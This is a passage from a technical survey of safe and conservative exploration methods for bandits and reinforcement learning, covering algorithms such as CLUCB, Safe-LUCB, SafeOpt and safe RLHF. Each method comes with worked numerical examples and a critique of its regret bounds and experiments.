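where σ measures the noise, and $B$ and $D$ are upper limits on the lengths of $\theta^*$ and the feature vectors.

The left side is the least that the baseline rounds have saved. The last term on the right is the total allowance for uncertainty, which grows roughly with the square root of the number of exploratory rounds. The preceding term grows in proportion to that number, because optimistic actions do as well as the best action apart from errors that the last term already covers. The proportional term eventually outgrows the allowance and makes the right side negative. Since $n$ can't be negative, the check can't fail after that.

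Maximizing the right side over $m$ shows that the number of baseline rounds is at most of order

$$\frac{d^2(B\sqrt{\lambda}+\sigma)^2}{\alpha r_l(\Delta_l+\alpha r_l)},$$

times a squared logarithm that doesn't involve the horizon. (The theorem as printed lacks the factor $1/(\alpha r_l)$, but the proof needs it.) If the baseline is sometimes optimal, so that $\Delta_l = 0$, halving the permitted loss roughly quadruples the bound.

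Kazerouni and colleagues present this as an improvement on Conservative UCB, whose bound on extra regret grows with log $T$. Part of the difference arises because Wu and colleagues, in deriving their bound, replaced each confidence interval's width factor with its value at the end of the run.

A constant bound can still be very large. With four features, vectors of length at most 1, σ = λ = 1, a baseline that earns 0.5, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives a bound of about 470 million baseline rounds if $\Delta_l = 0$.

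In simulations CLUCB did far better than that. Kazerouni and colleagues drew 100 actions with four random features each, took the tenth-best as the baseline and ran the algorithms for 40,000 rounds, averaging over 1,000 draws. CLUCB's regret per round stayed flat while it played only the baseline, then fell towards that of the same algorithm without the safety check. The flat phase was shorter for larger α. Over the first 1,000 rounds CLUCB never broke the constraint, while the unconstrained algorithm broke it in many, especially when α was small. But the actions and their features stayed the same throughout each run, so the experiment didn't test what happens when different users arrive. The rewards also followed the linear model exactly.

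If the company doesn't know the baseline's rewards, the learner can estimate them from the same ellipsoid. As in Wu and colleagues' version, it compares a low estimate of its own rewards with a high estimate of the baseline's, counting only the rounds in which it didn't play the baseline. The regret bound keeps the same order in the horizon. However, the two estimates can come from different weight vectors, so the learner still counts some of its uncertainty twice.

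### Less pessimistic checks and fixed inspection dates

*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* simulated a version of Conservative UCB that could check the constraint against the true mean rewards. That version's regret was almost the same as that of ordinary UCB, so nearly all of the extra regret in that simulation came from using pessimistic estimates in the check, not from the constraint itself.

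The paper's own algorithm, CLUCB2, changes the check in two ways. (Kazerouni and colleagues also used this name for their earlier version with an unknown baseline.) First, it counts the rewards the learner received from past exploration, minus a margin for luck, instead of assuming the worst case over the ellipsoid. A sum of rewards is a single number, so its margin doesn't grow with the number of features. With 35 features, noise of 0.1, δ = 0.01, λ = 0.5 and vectors of length at most 1, the margin after 10,000 exploratory rounds is about 86, while the ellipsoid's margin can reach 296.

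Second, when the optimistic action fails the check, CLUCB2 plays the action with the highest upper bound among those that pass, provided that bound is above the baseline's reward. Wu and colleagues had tried a similar rule and worried that it might not build up enough budget. The new proof gives CLUCB2 a regret bound of the same order as CLUCB's, but doesn't show that CLUCB2 improves on it.

The evidence for an improvement is therefore experimental. The researchers simulated 70 problems with ten arms and α = 0.05, and reported the one in which CLUCB2 had the smallest advantage. Over a million rounds, the new margin alone reduced regret by 43%, the new way of choosing actions alone by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%. In a linear problem with 30 actions and 100 features, the reduction was 38%, nearly all of it from the new way of choosing actions.

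They also used ratings from Jester, a collection of jokes rated by more than 73,000 people. The learner had to learn a new user's taste among 40 jokes while losing at most 1% against the tenth-best joke. CLUCB2 had less than half the regret of CLUCB. The simulation ran for 100,000 rounds per user, far more jokes than a real user would read.

The same paper relaxes the constraint to apply only at checkpoints, such as a manager's review every few days. Between reviews, the learner may fall below the required reward as long as playing the baseline until the next checkpoint would make up the shortfall. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per round, α = 0.1 and reviews are 1,000 rounds apart. A learner with no data can explore for the first 100 rounds, since 900 baseline rounds would bring it to the required 450 even if exploration earned nothing. Under the original constraint, it would have to play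 nine baseline rounds before its first experiment.

The bound on extra regret shrinks as the gaps between checkpoints grow, and it reaches zero once the gaps are long enough. In simulations over 20,000 rounds, the difference from ordinary UCB also shrank with longer gaps. A small difference remained even with a single check at the end, because the learner still used pessimistic estimates. The learner needs the length of the shortest possible gap as an input. If the manager may check at any time, the learner has to meet the constraint in every round.

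### Limits on rewards actually received

Every constraint so far in this section applies to expected rewards. Du and colleagues instead constrain the rewards the learner actually receives, and their method, GenCB, satisfies this constraint with certainty. Their example is a start-up that must cover its debts and can't accept even a small probability of failure. Making δ tiny in the earlier methods would also make failure less likely, but would increase regret.

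GenCB can wrap any standard bandit algorithm. It uses the check that Wu and colleagues used for adversarial rewards, which adds up the rewards received so far and assumes the next one will be zero. Unlike in the adversarial setting, the arms have fixed means, so the learner's gains can build up reliably. The total reward received differs from the sum of the arms' means by an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of pulls. As in CLUCB's proof, the proportional gains eventually exceed this difference, so the expected number of default rounds has a bound that doesn't depend on the horizon.

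The certainty depends on a default arm that gives a known, constant reward, as a bank deposit does. The reward from Zonlex's old page varies because each visitor either clicks or doesn't. If the first visitor doesn't click, the company has already earned less than 90% of the page's average, and no algorithm could have prevented it. Du and colleagues note that a reward within a known range would also work if the lower end is above zero, but Zonlex's reward is zero whenever a visitor doesn't click.

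### A limit on every round

Under a stage-wise constraint, the learner can't use good results from earlier rounds to offset a bad one, so each action has to meet the limit for every θ in the ellipsoid. At the start, the ellipsoid is so wide that often only the baseline does. Playing the baseline repeatedly doesn't help much, because this mostly narrows the ellipsoid in directions the learner already knows.

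One option is to change the baseline slightly. If rewards are never negative, a firm can move 10% of its advertising budget from the usual channel to a new one and still expect at least 90% of the usual return, while learning about the new channel. A site can do the same by sending each visitor to an untested page with probability 0.1, as in an A/B test. The expected reward then meets the 90% limit in every round, but only when averaged over the random choice of page. For a visitor who gets the new page, the expected reward may be far below the limit.

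Because gains from earlier rounds can't offset losses from exploration, a learner can widen its choice of permitted actions only by getting better information, which makes data from other learners especially valuable. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* applies the per-round limit to a network of learners that share information, and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* applies it to related tasks with a common structure. *Contextual Conservative Interleaving Bandits* (Takemura, 2023) extends per-round limits to systems that choose several actions at once, such as a list of recommendations, for users whose features change from round to round.

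### Rewards that aren't linear

A confidence ellipsoid requires a linear model, but many companies predict clicks with neural networks. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) replaces the ellipsoid with a bound on the total prediction error. It requires the learner's total cost to be at most $(1+\alpha)$ times the baseline's, which can be much stricter than the same percentage limit on reward. If reward is one minus cost, a baseline with a cost of 0.05 per round earns 0.95, so a 10% limit permits 0.005 of extra cost per round when applied to cost and 0.095 when applied to reward.

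Their first algorithm, C-SquareCB, predicts the cost of each of the $K$ actions with any regression method that updates after each observation. It then draws a candidate action at random, with lower probability for actions that look more expensive:

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{K+\gamma\,(\hat y_a-\hat y_{\min})},$$

where $\hat y_a$ is the predicted cost of action $a$ and $\hat y_{\min}$ the lowest prediction. The action with the lowest prediction gets the remaining probability. With γ = 100 and predicted costs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the probabilities are about 90%, 8% and 2%. γ rises as the learner explores more, which concentrates the choice on the best-looking action.

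The safety check adds up the predicted costs of exploration and the known costs of the baseline rounds, and then adds a margin of

$$16\sqrt{m\,\big(\mathrm{Reg}(m)+\log(4/\delta)\big)}.$$

$\mathrm{Reg}(m)$ bounds how far the predictions' total squared error over $m$ exploratory rounds can exceed that of the best function the regression method could have chosen. The square root appears because $m$ errors whose squares sum to $S$ can total at most $\sqrt{mS}$. For example, if the squared errors of 10,000 predictions sum to 16, the errors sum to at most 400. The argument assumes that the regression method can represent the true cost function.

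Taken literally, this margin is very cautious. With δ = 0.01 and the smallest $\mathrm{Reg}$ the theorem allows, the margin is 42 after one exploratory round. If the baseline's loss is 0.5 per round and the learner's predicted losses are no lower, a learner with a 10% limit has to wait until about round 850 to explore again.

The number of baseline rounds may now grow with the horizon, because its bound contains $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$. For suitable neural networks, this adds only a factor of $\log T$. The second algorithm, C-FastCB, uses a logarithmic measure of error. The main term of its regret bound depends on the best policy's total loss instead of the number of rounds. If the best policy loses 0.01 per round, its total loss over 10,000 rounds is 100, and the square root in the bound is 10 instead of 100, ignoring logarithms.

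Deb and colleagues tested both algorithms on six classification datasets over 5,000 rounds. The loss was 0.01 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, and the baseline gave every example the same label. Both algorithms had lower regret than the linear algorithm. With α between 0.02 and 0.1, they also satisfied the constraint where versions without a safety check violated it. However, a baseline that ignores its input is easy to beat, so these results are little evidence of how the algorithms would perform for a company with a well-tuned baseline. The proof also requires smooth activation functions and small random perturbations, and the experiments used neither.

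### When actions change later states

In a bandit, an action affects only the current round, but in reinforcement learning it also affects the state of the system and therefore the rewards available later. For example, a shop that orders too little this month starts the next one with empty shelves. An action that looks safe now can lead to a state from which even the baseline does badly, so returning to the baseline doesn't necessarily start rebuilding the budget.

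*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) considers several ways to state the constraint. The most natural is that the learner's realised total never falls below $(1-\alpha)$ times what the baseline would have earned. No algorithm can guarantee this. Suppose the baseline and the best policy each make a sale in the first step with probability 1/2, independently of each other. With probability 1/4, only the baseline would have made the sale, so the learner breaks the constraint after one step despite following the best policy. Allowing for this randomness would require slack that grows with the square root of time. Du and colleagues avoid the problem only because their default arm's reward is not random.

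The researchers also rejected comparing long-run average rewards, because a policy can earn much less than its long-run average while recovering from a bad state. Averaging over all possible runs of the learning algorithm would account for such states, but the operator sees only one run, and simulating the others in an estimated model would introduce errors that grow over time.

Garcelon and colleagues therefore treat the sequence of policies the learner has used as fixed and average only over the randomness in states and rewards. With high probability, the expected total reward of that sequence is at least $(1-\alpha)$ times the baseline's at every step. This matches the bandit constraint, which also uses the expected rewards of the actions the learner chose.

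The CUCRL2 algorithm keeps confidence intervals for the rewards and for the probabilities of moving between states. Before each phase, it finds the policy that would do best in the most favourable environment consistent with the data. It then estimates how well that policy would do in the least favourable environment, and uses similar worst-case estimates for all earlier policies. It subtracts an allowance from each estimate in case the policy starts in a bad state. If the total is too low, it runs the baseline for the whole phase.

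These allowances add up as the number of phases grows over time, so the bound on the number of baseline steps grows with the square root of the horizon. Overall regret is still of the same order as without the constraint. If the system returns to the same starting state after a fixed number of steps, as when each customer's visit starts afresh, the bound on the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

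The proof for the continuing case assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state, so it does not cover mistakes with permanent consequences, such as bankruptcy or a patient's death. The bound also depends on how long the slowest policy takes to get from one state to another, and the researchers leave open whether this dependence is avoidable.

In a simulated shop that can store six items and faces random demand, the baseline policy earned an average of 0.565 per month, 94% of the best policy's 0.603. Over 70,000 months and 100 runs, CUCRL2 followed the baseline at first, then mixed in new policies, and finally behaved like the unconstrained algorithm. CUCRL2 met the constraint throughout the first 15,000 months, while the unconstrained algorithm often failed to, particularly when the constraint was strict. To explore sooner, the tested version of CUCRL2 re-evaluated old policies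 with new data, a change the regret proof doesn't cover.

CUCRL2 needs an estimate for every state and action, which is impractical when states are continuous, such as positions or temperatures. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, drop the model of the environment and estimate each policy directly from past episodes. If a policy π would have been more likely to take the actions in an episode, that episode counts for more. Its importance weight is

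$$w = \frac{\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\sum_i \frac{N_i}{N}\prod_{h=1}^{H}\mu_i(a_h\mid s_h)},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $N_i$ of the $N$ past episodes came from policy $\mu_i$. The probabilities of moving between states cancel out, because they are the same for every policy.

Their algorithm, COPTIMIST, averages the weighted rewards and caps very large weights. The cap makes the estimate more stable but introduces some bias. In each episode, the algorithm selects the policy with the highest upper bound and runs it only if the lower bounds of all policies so far, including the new one, add up to enough to meet the constraint. Otherwise it runs the baseline. The constraint holds with high probability, and the bound on the number of baseline episodes grows logarithmically with the total number of episodes.

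This works only if no policy the learner might choose differs too much from the mixture of those it has already run. Small differences in action probabilities multiply over an episode. If all past data came from a policy that chose each recorded action with probability 0.5, and the new policy would choose each with probability 0.6, a 20-step episode has a weight of 38. Daoudi and colleagues therefore have to restrict the class of policies in advance. Within that class, the policies least like those already run tend to have the most uncertain estimates. This uncertainty makes the optimistic rule favour them, but it also reduces their lower bounds, so they are the hardest to get past the safety check.

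## Constrained bandits with a separate limit on harm

A conservative constraint applies only to reward, so it can allow harm that leaves reward unchanged or raises it. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) gives the example of a company deciding when its app should notify customers. More notifications bring more engagement, but some customers get tired of them and opt out. If reward measures engagement, a learner could beat the old policy in every round while driving customers away.

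A constrained bandit maximizes reward while keeping a separate harm signal below a threshold τ. For example, the signal could be 1 if a customer opts out and 0 otherwise.

The threshold can apply to the whole run or to each round, in which case it is called a stage-wise limit. In "bandits with knapsacks", each action uses up part of a fixed total budget, and the run ends when the budget is gone. Suppose the company accepts 300 opt-outs among 1,000 customers. Under a total budget, a learner could send the first 600 customers a notification that makes half of them opt out, and then stop. A stage-wise limit of 0.3 rules out that notification because its expected cost is 0.5. But a stage-wise limit doesn't cap the total, so 10,000 customers at 0.3 each would produce an expected 3,000 opt-outs. A total budget suits a resource that can run out, such as money, while a stage-wise limit is better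 for protecting each user and is used in most work on safe exploration with cost signals.

### Growing a set of certified actions

The learner doesn't know the costs in advance, so it doesn't know which actions the limit permits. Safe linear bandits handle this with the linear model from the previous section. There is now one set of weights for reward and another for cost, and the learner has to estimate both. In each round it does the following:

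1. It computes a confidence ellipsoid for the reward weights and another for the cost weights.
2. It computes each action's pessimistic cost, the highest cost under any weights in the cost ellipsoid.
3. It keeps the actions whose pessimistic cost is at most τ. These form the certified set.
4. It plays the certified action with the highest optimistic reward.

As with the conservative algorithms, the limit holds in every round as long as the cost ellipsoid contains the true weights, and the choice in the last step affects only regret.

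A drug trial with one unknown number shows how the set of doses known to be safe grows. The dose runs from 0 to 1, and the expected harm from side effects is a slope times the dose. The doctor knows the slope is at most 1 and wants an expected harm of at most 0.3, so doses up to 0.3 are known to be safe before anyone has tried the drug. The true slope is 0.4, so the highest dose within the limit is 0.75. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the learner allows a margin of three standard errors, and its estimates happen to equal the true slope.

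| Patients so far | Dose given to the last 25 | Highest plausible slope | Highest certified dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 25 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 75 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

The highest certified dose grows quickly at first because higher doses give clearer evidence about the slope. Growth then slows, and certifying a dose of 0.74 takes about 5,800 patients. The learner never certifies 0.75, because that would require knowing the slope exactly.

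### What caution costs in regret

In a constrained bandit, regret compares the learner with the best action that meets the limit. That action may lie outside the certified set for a long time, and the learner loses reward until it can use that action or one close to it.

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) deals with this by exploring first. Its algorithm, Safe-LUCB, uses a known bound on the weights to find a small starting set of actions, as the doctor did. It plays random actions from this set for a fixed number of rounds and then follows the four steps above. The learner estimates the cost from the rewards instead of observing it, because a known matrix relates the cost to the same unknown weights that determine the reward. One of the paper's motivating cases is a power company that manages demand without overloading the grid.

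The length of the random phase depends on how far the best permitted action lies below the limit. If this gap is $\Delta$ and the learner knows it, a phase proportional to $(\log T)/\Delta^2$ is enough to certify the best action. Regret over the whole run is then of order $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms, as it would be without a constraint. But the constants are large. One example has two features, vectors of length at most 1, noise of 0.1, a limit of 0.5, δ = 0.01, λ = 1, a matrix that only rotates the features, and a run of 10,000 rounds. The formula gives about 3,700 random rounds for a gap of 0.2 and about 14,900, which is longer than the run, for a gap of 0.1.

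If the best permitted action lies exactly on the limit, no finite random phase is guaranteed to certify it. After $n$ random rounds, the edge of the certified set is off by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which adds about $T/\sqrt{n}$ regret over the rest of the run. The random phase adds about $n$. These two amounts are equal when $n = T^{2/3}$, and Amani and colleagues prove regret of this order for this case. For a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{T}$.

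This case is common, because the best permitted dose is on the limit whenever a larger dose brings both more benefit and more harm. Amani and colleagues also prove only the slower rate when the learner doesn't know the gap. They suggest estimating the gap during the random phase and ending that phase early if the gap looks large. This worked well in their simulation, but they don't prove a better bound for it.

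Pacchiano and colleagues get back to order $\sqrt{T}$, without needing to know the gap, in a setting where the learner observes costs directly. Their algorithm, LC-LUCB, has no random phase. It starts from a known safe action with cost $c_0$ and reward $r_0$, and moves from there towards better actions. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and the safe action costs 0.1. The best action costs exactly 0.3, but its pessimistic cost is still 0.7. The learner can't certify it, but it can certify a mixture of one-third of the best action and two-thirds of the safe one, since

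$$\tfrac13\times 0.7+\tfrac23\times 0.1=0.3.$$

Playing the mixture provides data about the best action. Once the pessimistic estimate of that action's cost has fallen to 0.5, the learner can give the action half of the weight in the mixture.

The learner also needs a reason to choose such mixtures over familiar actions. LC-LUCB provides one by exaggerating its uncertainty about reward. It multiplies the margin in the optimistic reward by

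$$1+\frac{2(1-r_0)}{\tau-c_0},$$

where 1 is the highest possible expected reward. If the safe action has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1, the multiplier is 6. If its cost is 0.28, the multiplier is 51. The regret bound grows in the same way and, ignoring logarithms, is of order

$$\left(1+\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\right)d\sqrt{T}.$$

A safe action that barely meets the limit is a poor place to start because it leaves little room to mix in other actions.

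### Why the learner needs a safe start

If the limit applies from the first round, the learner must satisfy it before it has any data. Pacchiano and colleagues call knowledge of a safe action "absolutely necessary" for this reason. The learner can estimate that action's cost and reward by playing it repeatedly, but someone has to know beforehand that it is safe.

Safe-LUCB uses the known bound on the weights to find safe first actions, so its guarantee depends on that bound being correct. If the doctor believed that the slope was at most 1 and it was really 2, the first dose of 0.3 would have an expected cost of 0.6, twice the limit.

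Even a learner that starts with a known safe action can get stuck on it. The learner can certify a new action only if data from certified actions give information about its cost. If the arms are separate and share no features, playing the safe arm gives no information about the others, so the learner has to stay on the safe arm forever. Pacchiano and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the learner can take any fraction of a step from the safe action towards any other action. This assumption holds for doses and advertising budgets, but not for all-or-nothing actions such as surgery.

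The learner also gets stuck if its safe action lies exactly on the limit. In the mixture above, the best action's share is the safe action's distance from the limit (0.2) divided by 0.6, so the share would be zero if that distance were zero.

A learner may also expand its certified set too slowly because nothing leads it to gather the right data. In one simulation by Amani and colleagues, Safe-LUCB had much higher regret without its random phase. Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, explore deliberately by combining known safe arms with exploratory ones. They require a minimum expected reward in each round, and their algorithm's expected regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$. Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, use Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible set of weights at random and acts as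 if it were true. They find that this randomness expands the certified set better than UCB-based rules do.

### Limiting the average of a random choice

With separate arms, the learner can make progress if the limit applies to the expected cost of its policy instead of to each action it takes. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) study this looser limit in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*. In their simulations, four arms have mean rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and mean costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. If the limit is 0.1, only the first arm meets it, and its mean reward is 0.1. A policy that chooses between the first and fourth arms with equal probability also meets the limit, with an expected cost of 0.1 and an expected reward of 0.4.

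As in the A/B test in the previous section, the learner can also try an unknown arm with a small probability. Here that probability can be as high as 0.1, because no arm has a mean cost above 1 and the safe arm's mean cost is 0. If the safe arm's mean cost were 0.09, the probability could be at most about 0.011.

In each round, their algorithm for separate arms, OPB, finds the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. It never needs to mix more than two arms. Ignoring logarithms, its regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}/(\tau-c_0)$ for $K$ arms. The researchers also prove that no algorithm can have a worst-case regret below the order of

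$$\max\left\{\sqrt{KT},\ \frac{1}{(\tau-c_0)^2}\right\}.$$

With four arms and a million rounds, and ignoring constants, the second term is larger only if the safe arm's cost is within about 0.022 of the limit. So some extra regret is unavoidable when that cost is very close to the limit, but the bound doesn't show that the extra factor in OPB's regret is necessary in other cases.

This limit again holds only on average over the random choice, and half of the users in the example get an arm whose expected cost is twice the limit. This may be acceptable for notifications, but a patient assigned the riskier treatment doesn't benefit from another patient getting the safer one.

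### SafeOpt and smooth functions

Assumptions other than linearity can also let the learner generalize from one action to another. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, assumes that similar settings have similar results. Suppose an engineer is tuning a machine whose safety score must stay at or above zero and can change by at most 2 for each unit of change in the setting. If the score at setting 0.5 is 0.6, every setting from 0.2 to 0.8 must be safe. If the learner then tries 0.8 and measures 0.4, it can certify every setting up to 1.0.

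*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) describes a common form of the method. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at each setting from the results at nearby settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The learner identifies the certified settings that could still be the best and those that could expand the certified set if their results were good. It then tries the setting from either group whose result is most uncertain. SafeOpt may therefore try a setting that looks unlikely to perform well in order to expand the certified set.

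This still doesn't get the learner past an unsafe region. If the machine's safety score falls below zero between settings 1.1 and 1.3, the learner can't certify a path across the gap. It will never try a setting of 1.5, even if that setting is safe and better than all the others. At most, it can find the best setting in the region connected to its starting point.

The smoothness that a Gaussian process assumes for the function can also be wrong. According to Avery and colleagues, a later version of SafeOpt by Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoids relying on this assumption by counting actual violations. It widens its safety margin when violations become too frequent and narrows it when they are rare. If there are far too many, the margin becomes infinite and the learner returns to the settings known to be safe at the start. This keeps the share of violations over the run below a rate the operator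 chooses, even if the model is wrong.

The operator has to accept some violations in return. At a rate of 1%, the learner may harm 10 of 1,000 patients. The margin can also shrink to zero after a good period, so the learner accepts any setting whose estimated score is high enough, with no allowance for error. The method also requires observing whether each action was safe. Avery and colleagues extend it to comparisons with standard care by using a cautious estimate of how the same patient would have done under it, since nobody sees that outcome.

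### Limits on the harm that actually occurs

The linear bandits above limit only expected harm, so an individual user can still experience more harm than the limit. This risk can be greater for actions whose effects vary more. A high dose of a drug, for example, may raise both the average toxicity and its variation between patients. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) therefore limits the harm that each user actually experiences.

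In their model, the learner observes a patient's features $x$ and chooses a dose $a$ between 0 and 1. The realised cost is

$$C=g(a)\,\big(c(x)+\xi\big),$$

where $c(x)$ is the patient's expected cost at the full dose and $\xi$ is random noise. The dose-response function $g$ rises from 0 at dose 0 to 1 at the full dose, and the learner knows it. It multiplies the noise as well as the mean, so a higher dose has a less predictable effect. Reward follows the same pattern, with its own mean and noise.

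The requirement is that the realised cost stays within τ with probability at least 1 − δ in each round. The researchers assume that the noise has scale κ, in the sense that the probability of it exceeding any positive value $z$ is at most $e^{-z^2/(2\kappa^2)}$. Their Lemma 1 gives a sufficient condition:

$$g(a)\left(c(x)+\kappa\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\right)\le\tau.$$

The cost exceeds τ only if the noise exceeds $\tau/g(a)-c(x)$. By the assumption on the noise, this has probability at most δ if $\tau/g(a)-c(x)$ is at least $\kappa\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}$. Rearranging this inequality gives the condition. A limit on expected cost would require only $g(a)\,c(x)\le\tau$.

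Suppose $g(a)=a$, the expected cost at the full dose is 0.2, the noise scale is 0.1 and the limit is 0.3. The expected-cost rule permits the full dose, since 0.2 is below 0.3. But if the noise is Gaussian, it exceeds the remaining 0.1 about 16% of the time. With δ = 0.05, the square-root factor is 2.45, and the highest dose that the realised-cost rule permits is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.2+0.245}\approx 0.67.$$

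The table compares the possible rules for 10,000 patients like this one, assuming Gaussian noise.

| Rule | Highest dose | Chance of a breach per patient | Average number of breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 0.3 | 1.00 | 15.9% | 1,587 |
| Exact 5% limit, if the learner knows that the noise is Gaussian | 0.82 | 5% | 500 |
| Lemma 1 with δ = 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.7% | 72 |
| Lemma 1 with δ = 0.000005 | 0.43 | under 0.0001% | under 0.01 |

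The bound in Lemma 1 is conservative here because it has to hold for every kind of noise with the same scale. As a result, the patient gets a lower dose, 0.67 instead of 0.82.

The guarantee applies to each patient separately, so a 5% chance of a breach per patient permits about 500 breaches among 10,000 patients. A hospital that wants at most a 5% chance of any breach would have to divide δ by 10,000, as in the last row of the table. The dose then falls to 0.43, more than a third below the dose that the original δ allows.

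In practice, the learner doesn't know $c(x)$, so the algorithm, High Probability Constrained UCB, replaces it with a pessimistic estimate from a confidence ellipsoid, which has its own failure probability δ′. An unlucky noise draw harms one patient at a time, but if the ellipsoid misses the true weights, the learner may underestimate the toxicity for many similar patients and overdose all of them.

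Knowing the dose-response function $g$ gives the learner a safe start. A dose of zero causes no harm in this model, so the learner doesn't need past experience to identify a safe action. Known bounds on the weights and features also give it a safe positive dose to start from.

The function also makes it easy to learn from small doses. Dividing the observed cost by $g(a)$ gives $c(x)+\xi$, whose noise has the same scale at every dose. A dose of 0.01 is therefore as informative as a full dose, and the learner can't get stuck for lack of data as long as the dose is positive. The assumption that all the noise shrinks with the dose is a strong one, because real measurements also have errors that don't. If the test for side effects had an additional error of 0.05, dividing by 0.01 would turn it into an error of 5.

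The model can also fail if the learner assumes the wrong function. Suppose it uses $g(a)=a$, but the true response is $a^2$. At a dose of 0.3, the patient above has an average cost of 0.018. The learner divides by 0.3 and concludes that the full dose would have an average cost of 0.06, but the true figure is 0.2. With enough data at 0.3 to make its margin of error negligible, it would certify a dose of 0.98. With Gaussian noise, the cost at that dose would then exceed the limit about 14% of the time, almost three times the permitted rate. Dragazis and Pacchiano suggest that earlier studies could supply the function. But the function has to be the same for every patient, and a study of the whole population may not show whether it is.

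With $d$ features, regret is of order $d\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms, times a factor that grows as the limit τ gets smaller. The bound doesn't depend on δ, because the learner is compared with the best policy that obeys the same realised-cost rule. In the example, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.000005 lowers everyone's dose by more than a third without changing the regret bound. Regret measures how well the learner does under the rule, not how much benefit is lost by imposing it.

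In simulations with ten thresholds from 0.1 to 1, the algorithm breached the limit in 0.02% of rounds at every threshold. A method that limited only expected cost breached it in 23.9% of rounds at the strictest threshold and 13.2% at the loosest. These breaches don't contradict that method's guarantee, which doesn't cover realised costs. The researchers compared the methods only on breaches, so the results don't show how much the added safety reduced reward.

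They also used NASA data on ageing batteries, treating the electric current as the dose, the change in voltage as the reward and the temperature as the cost. They fitted a linear model to about half of the data and treated the fitted weights as the true ones when testing the algorithm. The test therefore gives little evidence of how the method would perform if costs weren't linear. Dragazis and Pacchiano leave clinical data to future work.

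### Safe exploration from human feedback

All of these methods need a numerical measure of harm after each action. For a language model, the only feedback available may be people's opinions of its responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on such opinions, and some versions maximize helpfulness subject to limits on harm. These versions usually raise the penalty for harm after a violation, so the model can exceed the limit during training even if it ends up within it.

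Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, require every policy used during training to meet the limits. This includes the slightly altered policies that the algorithm tries out in order to find a direction of improvement. Each policy has an expected harmlessness score, and its margin is the amount by which this score exceeds the required minimum. The algorithm maximizes

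$$\text{helpfulness}+\eta\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log(\text{margin}_i),$$

where $m$ is the number of limits and η sets the strength of the second term. As a margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, which pushes the policy back towards safety.

In each iteration, the algorithm does the following:

1. It asks evaluators whether responses from the current policy are acceptable, and converts the share of positive answers into an estimated margin. It then subtracts an allowance for error.
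2. It alters the policy slightly in many random directions and asks evaluators to compare the new responses with the old ones. Both policies use the same random seed, so their responses differ only where the alteration changed a choice.
3. It combines the comparisons into an update, and keeps the update small enough that no margin loses more than half of its value.

The proof requires a starting policy known to meet every limit with room to spare, and a known formula that links people's answers to the underlying scores. The scores must also change smoothly with the policy. Whenever some margins are small, there must be a direction that improves all the small margins at once. This last condition could fail if two limits conflict, for example if making answers less deceptive also made them less private.

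Chen and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 3 billion parameters, training only an add-on with 8 parameters. Two other models scored helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers simulated human answers from these scores. Over three runs, helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74 and no policy went over the limit. A method designed to meet the limit only on average reached a helpfulness of 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies were over the limit.

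Real people could hardly provide this much feedback. The judgments of acceptability alone required 256 evaluators for each of 1,024 responses per iteration, or about 79 million answers over 300 iterations. In theory, halving the permitted distance from the best policy requires at least 256 times as many answers. The limit on harm applies to a policy's expected score, so a policy can meet it while some of its responses are harmful.

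The guarantee also weakens as training continues. The earlier linear bandits use confidence ellipsoids that hold for all rounds at once with a single failure probability. Here, each iteration makes new estimates that fail with probability up to δ, so the proof allows a total failure probability of $T\delta$ over $T$ iterations. With δ = 0.0001, that is 3% after 300 iterations and 20% after 2,000. To keep the total at 5% over 2,000 iterations, the operator has to set δ to 0.000025. With three limits, the main error terms then require about 2.3 times as many samples per iteration as a single iteration with a 5% failure probability would. Choosing δ this way requires knowing in advance how long training will last. If the learner never stops, $T\delta$ eventually reaches 1 for any fixed δ and the proof guarantees nothing, so the operator would have to keep lowering δ.

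## Off-policy evaluation and the error of its estimates

The learners described so far try uncertain actions on real users. Off-policy evaluation instead uses records of the old policy to estimate how a new one would perform before anyone encounters it.

Suppose Zonlex's old policy shows each visitor page A with probability 0.9 and page B with probability 0.1. The company wants to know how many clicks per visitor it would get if it always showed B. In its log of 10,000 visits, about 1,000 visitors saw B and about 50 of those 1,000 clicked, so the answer seems to be 0.05.

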